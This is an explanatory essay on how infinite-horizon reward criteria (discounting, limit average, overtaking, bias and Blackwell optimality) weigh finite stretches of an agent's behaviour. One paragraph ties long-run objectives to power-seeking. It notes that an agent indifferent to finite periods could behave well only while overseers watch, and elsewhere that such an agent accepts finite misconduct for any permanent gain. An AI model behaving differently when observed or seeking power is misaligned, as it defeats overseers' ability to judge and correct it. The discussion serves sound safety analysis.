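# Why agents that maximize long-run reward are indifferent to any finite stretch of behavior

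## How an agent can value rewards that never end

Economists, engineers and computer scientists often describe a decision-maker as an agent that receives a numerical reward at each time step and tries to get as much reward as possible. If the steps eventually stop, the agent can add up the rewards and pick the course of action with the largest total. If the steps go on forever, the total is usually infinite, and the agent needs another rule for ranking endless sequences of rewards. Several such rules exist, and they differ in how much weight they give the near future. Under one widely used rule, the rewards in any finite period, however long, have no effect on the ranking.

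The problem comes up wherever a process has no natural end. Economists encounter it when they compare savings plans over an unlimited number of generations, game theorists when they study players who face each other repeatedly, and AI researchers when they design programs that run continuously.

### Agents, policies and reward streams

Much of the current work on the problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns through trial and error which actions bring reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. A state describes the current situation, such as the position of a self-driving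 car or the health of a patient, and an action is something the agent can do there, such as steering left or prescribing a particular drug. On each step the agent observes the state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment then moves to a new state. The chances of landing in each new state depend only on the present state and action, so the present state must include anything from the past that still matters.

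A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. An agent that follows a policy receives a reward stream, an endless sequence of numbers r₀, r₁, r₂, …, one per step. If the environment involves chance, the same policy can produce many streams, so theorists compare policies by expected value, which is the average value of the possible streams weighted by their probabilities. Without chance, each policy produces one stream, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a stream. Most of the important ideas already appear in this simple case.

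No real machine runs forever, so the endless stream is an idealization for cases where the end is far off or its timing is unknown. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, points out that people often decide how long to run a system based on how well it performs, so its designer cannot specify the lifespan in advance. Some tasks split into separate rounds, as games of chess do. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, use the term "continuing problems" for tasks that do not. Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, give scheduling, queueing and the control of communication networks as typical examples.

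### Why adding everything up fails

An agent can't always compare endless streams of rewards by adding up their terms. Suppose one stream gives a reward of 1 on every step and another gives 2. The second is better because its reward is higher on every step, but both running totals grow without limit, so both sums are infinite. A stream that gives a reward of −1,000,000 on each of its first thousand steps and then 1 on every step after that also has an infinite sum. Other streams have no sum. If the rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never approaches a single value.

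In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) treat an infinite total reward as nonexistent, and they do not allow an infinite value to be compared with any other value, finite or infinite.

The plain sum works for some problems, but it runs into trouble when rewards keep coming. If the agent is certain to reach a goal and receives nothing afterwards, only finitely many terms matter. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), accept undiscounted totals in many problems of this kind.

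### Discounting

The most common repair is to shrink each reward according to how late it comes. The agent has a discount factor, written γ (gamma), which is a number below one. It multiplies a reward that arrives after t steps by γ to the power t, so the value of a stream is

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%.

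This sum is finite for every stream whose rewards stay within fixed bounds. For a stream that gives a reward of 1 on every step, the first n terms add up to (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which approaches 1/(1 − γ) as n grows because γⁿ shrinks toward zero. This limit is the highest value any stream with rewards between 0 and 1 can have. At γ = 0.99, it is 100. A stream that gives a reward of 2 on every step has a value of 200, so it now ranks higher, as it should.

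Chen and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon because it indicates how far ahead rewards remain significant. Hutter uses a slightly different measure, the number of steps that carry half of the total weight, which is about 69 at γ = 0.99. He estimates that at γ = 0.95 an agent will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. Dewanto and Gallagher show that the rewards after the first τ steps contribute at most γ to the power τ, times the largest possible reward, divided by 1 − γ. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, all the rewards after the first 1,000 steps add less than 0.005 to a value that can reach 100. In practice, then, a discounting agent ignores everything after some finite point.

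Whether that is reasonable depends on where the discount factor comes from. Sometimes it comes from the problem itself. Money now is worth more than money later, and a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to an interest rate of about 1% per step. The rewards might also end. Suppose that after each step there is a 1% chance that the agent stops for good, whatever it does. The agent then collects the reward at step t only if it survives that long, which has probability 0.99 to the power t, so its expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum.

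In other problems, nothing in the environment corresponds to γ, and Dewanto and Gallagher call the discount factor artificial. Analysts introduce it to keep the sums finite and to make the algorithms behave well. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) notes that choosing its value for a specific application is known to be difficult. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* objects that in many realistic AI problems it is hard to justify counting future rewards for less than present ones at all.

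Two alternatives avoid discounting. The limit average, or gain, ranks reward streams by the value that their average reward per step approaches as the number of steps grows without bound. It therefore "ignores any return gathered in finite time" (Grand-Clément and Petrik). The overtaking criterion ranks one stream above another if its running total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed positive amount. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (2017) discusses a closely related criterion that can distinguish between policies with the same average reward.

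### Settle or invest

A small example shows how these rules differ. An agent chooses once between two options. "Settle" gives a reward of 1 per step forever. "Invest" gives 0 for the first N steps and then 1.1 per step forever. An agent that invests gives up N steps of reward for a permanent 10% increase.

For a discounting agent, Settle is worth 1/(1 − γ). The rewards from Invest form the same kind of series, but they are 1.1 times as large and start N steps late, so every term carries an extra factor of γ to the power N. Invest is therefore worth 1.1 × γᴺ/(1 − γ). The divisor 1 − γ is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves a simple condition. The agent invests only if

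γᴺ > 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909.

Since γ is below one, γᴺ eventually drops below 0.909 as N grows. At γ = 0.99, Settle is worth 100, while Invest is worth about 100.5 with a wait of 9 steps and about 99.5 with a wait of 10. The agent therefore chooses Invest only if the wait is at most 9 steps. This limit depends on γ.

| Discount factor | Value of Settle | Longest wait the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 steps |
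| 0.95 | 20 | 1 step |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 95 steps |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 953 steps |

For discount factors near one, the longest acceptable wait is a little under a tenth of the effective horizon. The exact threshold is the natural logarithm of 1.1, about 0.0953, divided by the natural logarithm of 1/γ. Because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the reward, even an enormous reward does not justify a very long wait. If Invest eventually paid 1,000 per step instead of 1.1, an agent with γ = 0.99 would wait at most 687 steps.

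With discounting, both the length of the waiting period and its severity count against investing. If Invest gives a reward of −10 on each of the first N steps instead of 0, the condition becomes γᴺ > 11/11.1, or about 0.991. At γ = 0.99 the agent then refuses to wait even one step, and at γ = 0.999 the longest wait it accepts falls from 95 steps to 9.

### Taking the discount away

The table also shows that the longest wait the agent will accept grows as the discount factor approaches one. Take a wait of 50 steps as an example. The permanent raise of 0.1 per step is worth 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99, 100 at γ = 0.999 and 1,000 at γ = 0.9999. The agent loses 1.1 for each of the 50 steps it waits, which comes to at most 55 after discounting. At γ = 0.99 the loss is about 43, so the agent settles. At γ = 0.999 it is about 54, so the agent invests. The loss from any finite wait is bounded,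 while the value of the raise grows without limit as γ approaches one, so the agent will accept any finite wait if its discount factor is high enough.

The same pattern holds well beyond this example. Naik and colleagues describe a loop of three states, A, B and C, in which the step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two steps give none. The average reward is 1 per step wherever the agent starts, but starting at A is better than starting at B because the first reward comes sooner. At γ = 0.8, A and B have values of 6.15 and 3.93, and at γ = 0.99 they have values of 101.01 and 98.99. The difference stays close to 2 while the values grow, so the advantage of starting at A shrinks from more than a third of A's value to about a fiftieth.

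The figures above suggest that without discounting, there is no limit on how long the agent will wait, but they leave open how it treats the income it loses while waiting. It might count the N missing rewards as a real loss that the permanent raise outweighs, or it might give them no weight. Unlimited patience also may not lead to good results. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter describes an agent that can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work, where a day of holiday gives a reward of 1 and a day of work gives 0. If the agent lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. If it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The holiday starts later as the lifetime grows, and an agent that carries this pattern to the limit works forever and gets no reward. Alternating two days of work with four days of rest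 would have given an average reward of two thirds per day. Hutter summarizes the problem as "immortal agents are lazy", and he warns that letting the discount factor approach one is prone to the same problems.

These questions matter in practice because some researchers propose undiscounted objectives for AI systems. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), for example, adopts the average reward for agents that never stop learning, on the grounds that its emphasis on long-term performance suits them. Having such an objective is different from having a long task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes language-model agents that manage a simulated vending-machine business over runs of more than 20 million tokens, the fragments of text that these models process. In some runs, the agents fall into loops from which they rarely recover. These are failures of reliability, and they can happen to an agent whose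 objective covers only the next few steps.

The worry about long-run objectives is that they may lead agents to seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Staying in operation and acquiring resources or information are standard examples, and most of them amount to gaining power. Power often takes time and effort to build up and, like Invest, brings rewards only later. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 will turn it down if the build-up takes too long, but an agent that cares only about long-run outcomes may accept a build-up of any length. Its overseers can watch it only for a finite time, and if its objective gives that time no weight, the agent loses nothing by behaving well while they watch.

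## The limit average gives every finite stretch zero weight

To find the limit average of a reward stream, take the average of its first T rewards,

A(T) = (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1})/T,

and let T grow without bound. If A(T) approaches a fixed value, that value is the limit average. For environments that involve chance, Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, define the gain of a policy in the same way, using the expected total of the first T rewards. The stream that alternates between 1 and −1 has no sum, but it does have a limit average. Its running total is always 0 or 1, so A(T) is at most 1/T and approaches 0.

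The average A(T) does not always converge. *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance* (Marinacci, 1998) gives the example of a stream with two 1s, then four 0s, then eight 1s, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. Each run is long enough to pull the average back, so A(T) keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. If each run is 99 times as long as the one before, A(T) swings between about 1% and 99%.

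In such cases theorists usually take the lower limit, which is the highest level that the average eventually stays above, give or take an arbitrarily small margin. For Marinacci's stream it is 1/3. Marinacci considers this choice rather crude, since there are many other ways to rank such streams. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) uses the upper limit instead. With finitely many states and actions, the choice between the two limits makes no difference for a stationary policy, one that responds to each state in the same way every time, because its expected average always settles.

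### Why a finite stretch drops out

Suppose that all rewards lie between −M and M, and that two streams differ only in their first N steps. On each of those steps they differ by at most 2M, so their running totals differ by at most 2MN. After step N the gap between the totals stops changing. For every T larger than N, the two averages therefore differ by at most

2MN/T.

If two reward streams differ only during a finite stretch, then after it ends, their averages over the first T steps differ by a fixed total divided by T. This difference goes to zero as T grows, so the streams have the same limit average. If the averages don't converge, they still have the same lower and upper limits. With rewards between −10 and 10 and a stretch of 1,000 steps, the averages differ by at most 0.02 after a million steps and 0.00002 after a billion.

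The same bound covers delays. If an agent waits k steps before a stream begins, or skips the first k rewards, the average changes by at most 2Mk/T. Marinacci calls the property that payoffs in any finite number of periods do not matter "time invariance", and he connects it to discounting. Multiplying a discounted value by 1 − γ puts it on a per-step scale, so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. By a classic theorem, this rescaled value approaches the limit average as γ approaches 1, if either limit exists. Any rule that treats perfect patience as this limit of discounting must therefore also give any finite number of periods zero weight.

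Settle has a limit average of 1. The average of the first T rewards from Invest is 1.1 − 1.1N/T, where N is the length of the wait. This approaches 1.1 as T grows, so the agent chooses Invest however long the wait is. Making the wait worse doesn't change the choice. If each step of waiting brings a reward of −10 instead of 0, the average is 1.1 − 11.1N/T, which has the same limit. With a wait of a million steps at −10, the agent still chooses Invest, even though its running total stays below Settle's until step 111 million.

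Here the agent at least gets a permanently higher reward for its sacrifice. Yu and Heidt describe a case in which it gets nothing. An agent moves among three states and can leave through one of them, s₁, for a place where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. From s₂, it can go straight to s₁ and lose K, or go through s₃ and collect 2 on the way. The detour is better by K + 2, and K can be arbitrarily large, but both routes have a gain of 1. The algorithm that Yu and Heidt study eventually finds a policy with the best possible gain, and if it looks for the quickest way out, it takes the direct route and loses K.

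Grand-Clément and colleagues call this an important limitation of the average and illustrate it with medicine. Doctors want a patient to survive until discharge, but they also care about the patient's condition along the way. If two treatments lead to the same long-run outcome but one causes months of avoidable pain, the limit average ranks them equally.

The proof concerns the rewards in a finite stretch and assumes that later rewards stay the same. An agent's early actions can still matter a great deal if they change those later rewards. Losing an arm, which Hutter mentions as an example of something irreversible, can lower the limit average by reducing the reward on every later step, even though the pain of the injury has no weight in that average.

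### Losses that never end

Some endless patterns of misconduct also have zero weight. Suppose an agent misbehaves at every perfect-square step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). It never stops, and if each violation does the same harm, the total harm grows without limit. But the first T steps contain at most √T squares, so if rewards lie between −M and M, the violations change the average by at most 2M/√T, which goes to zero. The first million steps contain 1,000 violations, or one in a thousand, and the first trillion contain a million, or one in a million.

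The natural density of a set of steps is the value that its share of the first T steps approaches as T grows. Changing the rewards on a set with density zero leaves the limit average the same. Violations on every tenth step have a density of 0.1, so if each one reduces that step's reward by 1, together they lower the average by 0.1. An agent that maximizes the limit average therefore has a reason to avoid violations that recur at a steady rate, but not violations so rare that their density is zero.

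Losses of this kind are common in machine learning. An agent that does not know its environment has to keep trying actions that look inferior, in case they turn out to be better. Researchers measure the loss as regret, the amount by which the agent's total reward falls short of T times the best possible average. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, study agents that face several possible models of the environment and are judged by the worst case. They prove that a policy is optimal on average if its expected regret grows more slowly than T under every model. Good learning algorithms typically have regret that grows like √T, as in the example of the squares.

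An optimal policy's accumulated loss can also grow much faster. Wang and Si show that for any function that grows more slowly than T, such as T^0.99, there can be an optimal policy whose loss outgrows it. A loss that grew at exactly the rate T^0.99 would still average about 0.76 per step after a trillion steps, even though its limit average is zero. But in the worst case, no policy can stay ahead of the optimal average by more than a fixed total amount.

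The length of a bad stretch can also be random. If the stretch is certain to end, it is finite in every outcome, so the proof applies to each outcome. The expected averages agree too, even when the expected length of the stretch is infinite. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the agent misbehaves for 2 steps if that happens on the first toss, 4 steps if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible length adds 1 to the expected length, which is therefore infinite. But over the first 1,048,576 steps (2 to the power 20), the expected number of bad steps is only 21, or 0.002% of the total.

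The limit average gives misconduct zero weight only if the misconduct is certain to end. If there is a 1% chance that it never ends, and it lowers reward by 1 per step, the expected limit average falls by 0.01. Yu and Heidt rely on the case where the stretch is certain to end in their proof. Their agent may wander for a random time before it settles in one region, and the rewards it collects on the way do not affect its gain.

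### Dictatorship of the present and of the future

Economists face the same problem when each step is a generation and each reward is that generation's utility. Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, calls a criterion a dictatorship of the present if it disregards the utility of all generations after some point, and a dictatorship of the future if it is unaffected by the utility of any finite number of generations.

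Chichilnisky finds that discounted sums are dictatorships of the present for any discount factor, because the generations after some point add only a negligible amount. Each of those generations still has a small positive weight, and the point after which they can't change the ranking depends on which streams are being compared. At γ = 0.99, Invest with a wait of 9 steps is worth about 0.49 more than Settle. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1.1, no change to either stream after the first 550 steps could reverse that ranking.

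Chichilnisky classifies long-run averages and the lower limit as dictatorships of the future. She traces the difficulty to treating generations equally. With a finite number of generations, each can have a weight of one divided by that number, but this weight shrinks to zero as the number grows. The long-run average therefore gives no single generation any weight, whereas discounting, which she classifies as a dictatorship of the present, gives every generation some weight, however small. She rejects both and proposes adding a discounted sum to a term for the long run.

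There are serious arguments for averages, however. Marinacci starts from complete patience, the idea that all periods count equally, and requires that a stream keep its value under any rearrangement that preserves how often each level of reward occurs. Requiring this for every rearrangement would be too strong for endless streams. A stream with a good reward on every second step would then have the same value as one with a good reward on every fourth step, because both contain infinitely many good and bad rewards and can be rearranged into each other. Together with time invariance and some technical conditions, Marinacci's requirement leads to a criterion that equals the limit average whenever that average exists.

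Li and Wakker (2024), in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, begin with streams that repeat a finite block forever. They show that four conditions on the ranking of such streams are equivalent to ranking them by their averages:

- The ranking is complete and consistent.
- Enough repetitions of an advantage can make up for any disadvantage.
- The order of outcomes within a block does not matter.
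- Outcomes that two blocks of the same length share at the same position do not affect the comparison between them.

Li and Wakker then extend the result to other streams. They accept that "only the long run matters," since fairness toward infinitely many generations makes any finite number of them negligible.

Each condition looks reasonable, so anyone who objects to the zero weight has to say which one to give up. But averages also conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that a change is an improvement if it makes some generations better off and none worse off. Raising the utility of one generation, or of a million, leaves the limit average the same. Even an improvement for every generation can leave it unchanged. For example, the stream 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is better at every step than a stream of zeros, but its first million terms add up to only about 14.4, and its limit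 average is also zero. Li and Wakker point out that the conflict over improvements for every generation disappears if any two different levels of utility are at least some fixed distance apart.

### The puzzle of free delays

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 per step until it presses a button and 1 per step forever afterwards. If it presses at step k, its average reward over the first T steps is 1 − k/T, which approaches 1 as T grows. The limit average is therefore 1 whether the agent presses now, tomorrow or in a billion steps, and 0 if it never presses.

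So at every step, pressing now is exactly as good as pressing one step later. An agent that decides anew at each step and breaks ties in favor of waiting will never press. Each postponement leaves its long-run average unchanged, but postponing forever forfeits all the reward from pressing. This can happen because the bound 2Mk/T goes to zero as T grows for any fixed delay k, but not if k grows in proportion to T. A discounting agent does not have this problem, because each further step of waiting loses it the reward of 1 it would have received on that step.

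If the agent presses with probability p at each step, its limit average jumps from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at every p above zero. A probability of one in a billion gives the same limit average as certainty, although the agent then waits about a billion steps on average before pressing.

Grand-Clément and colleagues describe a problem in which this kind of jump leaves an adversary with no best choice. The adversary wants to minimize the average reward, and it chooses the probability α of leaving a starting state that pays 0. After leaving, the process moves permanently to a state that pays −1, with probability 1 − α, or to one that pays 0, with probability α. For every α above zero, the average reward is −(1 − α), so a smaller α is always better for the adversary. But at α = 0, the process never leaves the starting state and the average is 0, the adversary's worst result.

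Hutter gives a version in which the agent gains by waiting. It receives nothing until it acts, and if it first acts at step k, it receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k. An agent with a lifespan of m steps should act at step m, so in the limit of an endless lifespan the agent never acts and gets no reward, as in the example of work and holidays. Hutter concludes that indifference to timing "can be catastrophic" for an endless lifespan. The limit average gives a one-time reward zero weight, so it ranks all of these plans equally. If acting at step k instead brought a reward of (k − 1)/k on every later step, each delay would raise the limit average, and there would be no best time to act.

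The puzzle does not arise for an agent restricted to deterministic stationary policies. Such an agent can only press the button immediately or never press it, and it presses because the limit average ranks never pressing below every plan that includes pressing. In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, some such policy is always optimal. The puzzle arises when the agent's choices can depend on the time, when it reconsiders at every step, or when waiting keeps improving the reward.

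### Indifference is not a wish to behave badly

An agent that maximizes the limit average has no reason to behave either well or badly during a finite period if its conduct then has no effect on later rewards. Yu and Heidt give a simple example. An agent can stay where it is and receive 0 forever, or leave, receive a single reward of either 1 or −1, and then get 0 forever. Leaving is better in the first case and worse in the second, but the long-run average is 0 whatever the agent does. Yu and Heidt's algorithm chooses by comparing these averages, so it has no basis for treating the two cases differently and may accept the penalty or pass up the reward. Which option a program picks can depend on details such as the order in which it lists its actions.

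Some optimal policies perform well from the start, and Wang and Si construct one for their setting of several possible models. The agent follows the best policy for the model it currently considers the worst case, while a statistical test checks whether its observations fit that model. If they don't, the agent switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of that stage. In the worst case, its total reward falls short of what the optimal average would yield over the same time by at most a fixed amount. Under the limit average, this policy ranks no higher than some whose total shortfall grows without bound. Distinguishing them requires a further criterion, such as a comparison of running totals.

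Any lasting difference, however small, breaks the tie. Suppose that bad conduct lowers the agent's reward by 10 per step for a million steps and then raises it by 0.001 per step forever. The agent needs 10 billion steps to recover the loss, but its limit average is higher, so it behaves badly. It would behave well for the same small permanent gain, however large the finite loss.

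## Overtaking counts finite losses but lets any lasting gain outweigh them

The limit average divides the running total by the number of steps, and this division makes finite differences disappear. The overtaking criterion compares the running totals themselves. For two reward streams x and y, let

D(T) = (x₀ − y₀) + (x₁ − y₁) + … + (x_{T−1} − y_{T−1})

be the amount by which x leads y after T steps. Then x overtakes y if the lower limit of D(T) is greater than zero. This means that from some step on, x's lead never falls below some fixed positive amount. If the environment involves chance, D(T) is the difference between the expected totals.

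The fixed amount rules out leads that shrink to zero. For example, the stream 1, 1/2, 1/4, … and the same stream delayed by one step, with a 0 in front, both add up to 2. The undelayed stream is always ahead, but its lead after T steps equals its latest reward, which approaches zero, so it does not overtake the other. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) point out in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* that an early version of the criterion, which the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, does prefer the undelayed stream.

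A weaker relation, "catching up", goes back to David Gale in 1967. Under this relation, x is at least as good as y if the lower limit of D(T) is zero or more. Stream x may then fall behind again and again, as long as its shortfalls shrink toward zero. Some authors call this relation "overtaking".

Both forms count finite differences. Suppose two streams are identical after the first million steps, but one collects 1,000 more reward during those steps. From then on D(T) stays at 1,000, so the stream with the extra reward is strictly better under both forms, while the limit average ranks the two equally. Under overtaking, the timing of the extra reward within the million steps doesn't matter, since only the total counts.

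Overtaking resolves the puzzle of the button that gives a reward of 1 per step once the agent has pressed it. Pressing now instead of one step later gives a permanent lead of 1, so the agent should press immediately. Overtaking does not help with Hutter's version, where acting at step k brings a single reward of (k − 1)/k. Waiting one more step adds 1/(k(k + 1)) to the total, and that lead is also permanent, so acting one step later is always better and there is no best time to act.

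### Any lasting gain repays any finite loss

Suppose that x first loses a total of L relative to y and then gains e on every step. After n steps of gaining, its lead is en − L. The lead reaches zero after L/e steps and then grows without limit, so x overtakes y for every finite L and every positive e, though it takes longer when L is larger or e is smaller.

In the choice between Settle and Invest, the agent that invests gives up 1 per step for N steps and then gains 0.1 per step. It needs 10N steps to recover the loss, so its total moves ahead of Settle's after step 11N. This happens after step 550 if N is 50, and after step 11 million if N is a million. Overtaking favors Invest for every N.

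The same reasoning applies whenever two streams have different limit averages. If the average of x exceeds that of y by d, then D(T)/T approaches d. Eventually D(T) exceeds dT/2, which grows without limit, so x overtakes y. An agent that switches from the limit average to overtaking therefore changes its choice only where the limit averages tie. It stops accepting finite losses that bring it nothing, but it still accepts any finite loss for a permanent gain, however small.

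### Rewards that thin out but never stop

In some of these ties, overtaking requires the agent to take a loss that the limit average does not require. Suppose an agent can accept a loss now in return for an extra reward of 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Only 20 of the first million steps bring the extra reward, and the fraction that do approaches zero as the steps continue. The limit average is therefore the same whether the agent accepts or declines.

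But the bonuses add up to infinity, so their total eventually exceeds any finite loss, and overtaking requires the agent to accept the loss. Recovering it can take extremely long. After a loss of 40, the agent breaks even at step 2³⁹ (about 550 billion) and moves ahead at step 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion). After a loss of 100, it moves ahead only at step 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰).

For a discounting agent with γ = 0.99, the endless series of bonuses is worth about 6.3. The agent would accept a loss of 40 only if its effective horizon were more than a trillion steps.

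This pattern cannot arise between stationary policies in an MDP with finitely many states. Adam Jonsson notes in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* that the expected rewards of such a policy are the sum of a repeating cycle and a remainder with a finite total. If two such streams have the same average, the difference between their running totals stays bounded. An endless series of ever rarer bonuses requires infinitely many states or a policy that depends on time.

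Overtaking and catching up also give different results for the doubling stream. Jonsson and Voorneveld compare it with a copy of itself that starts one step later. The original leads by 1 at each doubling step and is level at all the others. The lower limit of its lead is zero, so it does not overtake the copy. Catching up ranks the original strictly higher because it keeps regaining a lead of 1 and never falls behind.

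### Streams that overtaking cannot rank

Overtaking leaves some pairs of streams unranked. In an example from Jonsson, an agent chooses once between two actions and then alternates forever between two states, with rewards 2 and 0. One action gives the stream 2, 0, 2, 0, …, and the other adds an initial reward c, giving c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ….

The lead of the stream 2, 0, 2, 0, … alternates between 2 − c and −c. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead is positive after every odd number of steps and negative after every even number. Neither stream overtakes the other because neither stays ahead, and the catching-up criterion cannot rank them either. The problem therefore has no policy that is at least as good as every alternative. If we instead call a policy optimal when no other policy is better, both actions are optimal for every c between 0 and 2. The two streams have the same limit average, however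 large c is. Jonsson calls the average "unselective" and overtaking "overselective".

In 1966, Arthur Veinott proposed a solution called average overtaking. It averages the leads D(1), D(2), …, D(T) and takes the lower limit of that average, rather than requiring one stream to stay ahead. In the example, the average lead approaches 1 − c, so the agent should take 2 first if c is less than 1 and take c first if c is more than 1. At c = 1, the two are equally good. *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting* (Denardo and Miller, 1968) confirmed Veinott's conjecture that finite MDPs always have a stationary policy that is optimal in this sense.

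Thuijsman and Vrieze (1987), in *The Bad Match; A Total Reward Stochastic Game*, use the same averaging for two-player games. In one of their examples, a player alternately gains 2 and loses 2, so the running total alternates between 2 and 0. They value this stream at 1, the average of the running total. If the player loses first, the value is −1, although the limit average is zero in both cases. They also note that the value is plus or minus infinity whenever the limit average is not zero, so it helps compare streams only when their limit averages are equal.

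### Gain first, then bias

Discounting leads to the same order of priority. For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, the discounted value is

V = g/(1 − γ) + b + (terms that vanish as γ approaches 1).

Here g is the gain, or limit average, and b is the bias, the total by which the policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its gain. If the running total keeps cycling, the bias is the average of that total. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the formula to the statistician David Blackwell, who published it in 1962.

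In the three-state loop that Naik and colleagues describe, the gain is 1. An agent that starts at A receives rewards of 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, …, so its running excess over the gain cycles through 2, 1 and 0. Its bias is the average of these, which is 1. From B the excess cycles through −1, −2 and 0, so the bias is −1. At γ = 0.99, the first two terms, gain/(1 − γ) + bias, give 101 for A and 99 for B, both within 0.01 of the exact values.

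The difference between two policies' discounted values includes their difference in gain divided by 1 − γ. If the gains differ, this term grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the difference in bias stays fixed. The policy with the higher gain therefore has the higher discounted value when γ is close enough to 1, whatever the biases are. If the gains are equal, the term is zero, and the policy with the higher bias has the higher discounted value when γ is close enough to 1.

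Settle has a gain of 1 and a bias of 0. Invest has a gain of 1.1 and a bias of −1.1N, because it earns 1.1 less than its gain on each of the N waiting steps. If N is a million, Invest has a bias of −1.1 million, but it still ranks above Settle because its gain is 0.1 higher.

Bias optimality applies this order explicitly. A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest possible gain and, among the policies with that gain, the highest bias. *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem* breaks the search for such a policy into three simpler decision problems and describes the criterion as more selective than maximizing gain alone.

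*Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* (Kordabad, Zanon and Gros, 2022) adopts bias optimality because the gain "overlooks transients". Its formula subtracts the best attainable average reward from the reward at each step and sums the differences, which ranks policies by gain first without a separate rule. If the best average is 1.1, Settle falls short by 0.1 on every step, so its total is minus infinity, while Invest has a finite total of −1.1N.

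Bias therefore matters only when gains are exactly equal. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, study what this means for an agent that has to learn its environment from noisy observations. In their example, one policy has a gain of 2 and collects an extra reward early on, and a second policy has a gain of 2 + θ. The second policy is better if θ is even slightly positive, but if θ is exactly zero, the early reward makes the first policy better. No finite amount of data can show that θ is exactly zero rather than, say, a billionth.

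Boone and Tuynman's algorithm therefore treats actions as tied when their estimated difference is below a tolerance, which shrinks as data accumulate. The tolerance is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. They prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero. In the example with θ = 0, however, the agent cannot certify its recommendation in any finite time.

### From bias to Blackwell optimality

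Veinott later arranged these criteria in a sequence indexed by n, starting at n = −1. A policy is n-discount optimal if its lead in discounted value over any other policy, divided by (1 − γ)ⁿ, has a lower limit of at least zero as γ approaches 1. For n = −1, the lead is multiplied by 1 − γ, which leaves only the difference in gain in the limit. For n = 0, the lead is not rescaled, so the criterion ranks policies with equal gain by bias. In finite MDPs, 0-discount optimality, bias optimality and average overtaking optimality are equivalent.

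At n = 1, dividing by 1 − γ magnifies differences that would otherwise vanish. For example, the discounted values of a single reward of 1 now and a single reward of 1 one step later differ by 1 − γ. This difference goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so the two tie at n = 0. Dividing by 1 − γ gives a difference of 1, so the earlier reward is better at n = 1. Overtaking ranks the two equally because their running totals are the same after two steps.

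A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to one, which is equivalent to being n-discount optimal for every n. Dewanto and Gallagher credit Veinott with showing that it is enough to check n up to the number of states. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) lowers this limit to one that grows like the square root of the number of states when rewards are whole numbers of limited size.

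The criteria rank three pairs of streams as follows.

| Criterion | 1,000 extra early reward, or none, with the same tail | 2, 0, 2, 0, … or 1.5, 2, 0, 2, … | A reward of 1 now or one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit average | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Overtaking | Extra reward | No ranking | Tie |
| Average overtaking and 0-discount | Extra reward | 1.5, 2, 0, 2, … | Tie |
| Blackwell | Extra reward | 1.5, 2, 0, 2, … | Now |

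All of them choose Invest over Settle for every N.

### Every wait has its own threshold

If N is fixed, an agent could use a single high discount factor below one instead of Blackwell optimality, but no single factor works for every N. A discounting agent chooses Invest when γ is above (1/1.1)^(1/N), which is about 0.9905 for a wait of 10 steps, 0.99905 for 100 steps and 0.999905 for 1,000.

As N grows, the threshold approaches one, so no single discount factor below one is high enough for every wait. An agent with γ = 0.999999 refuses a wait of 100,000 steps that an agent using the overtaking criterion accepts.

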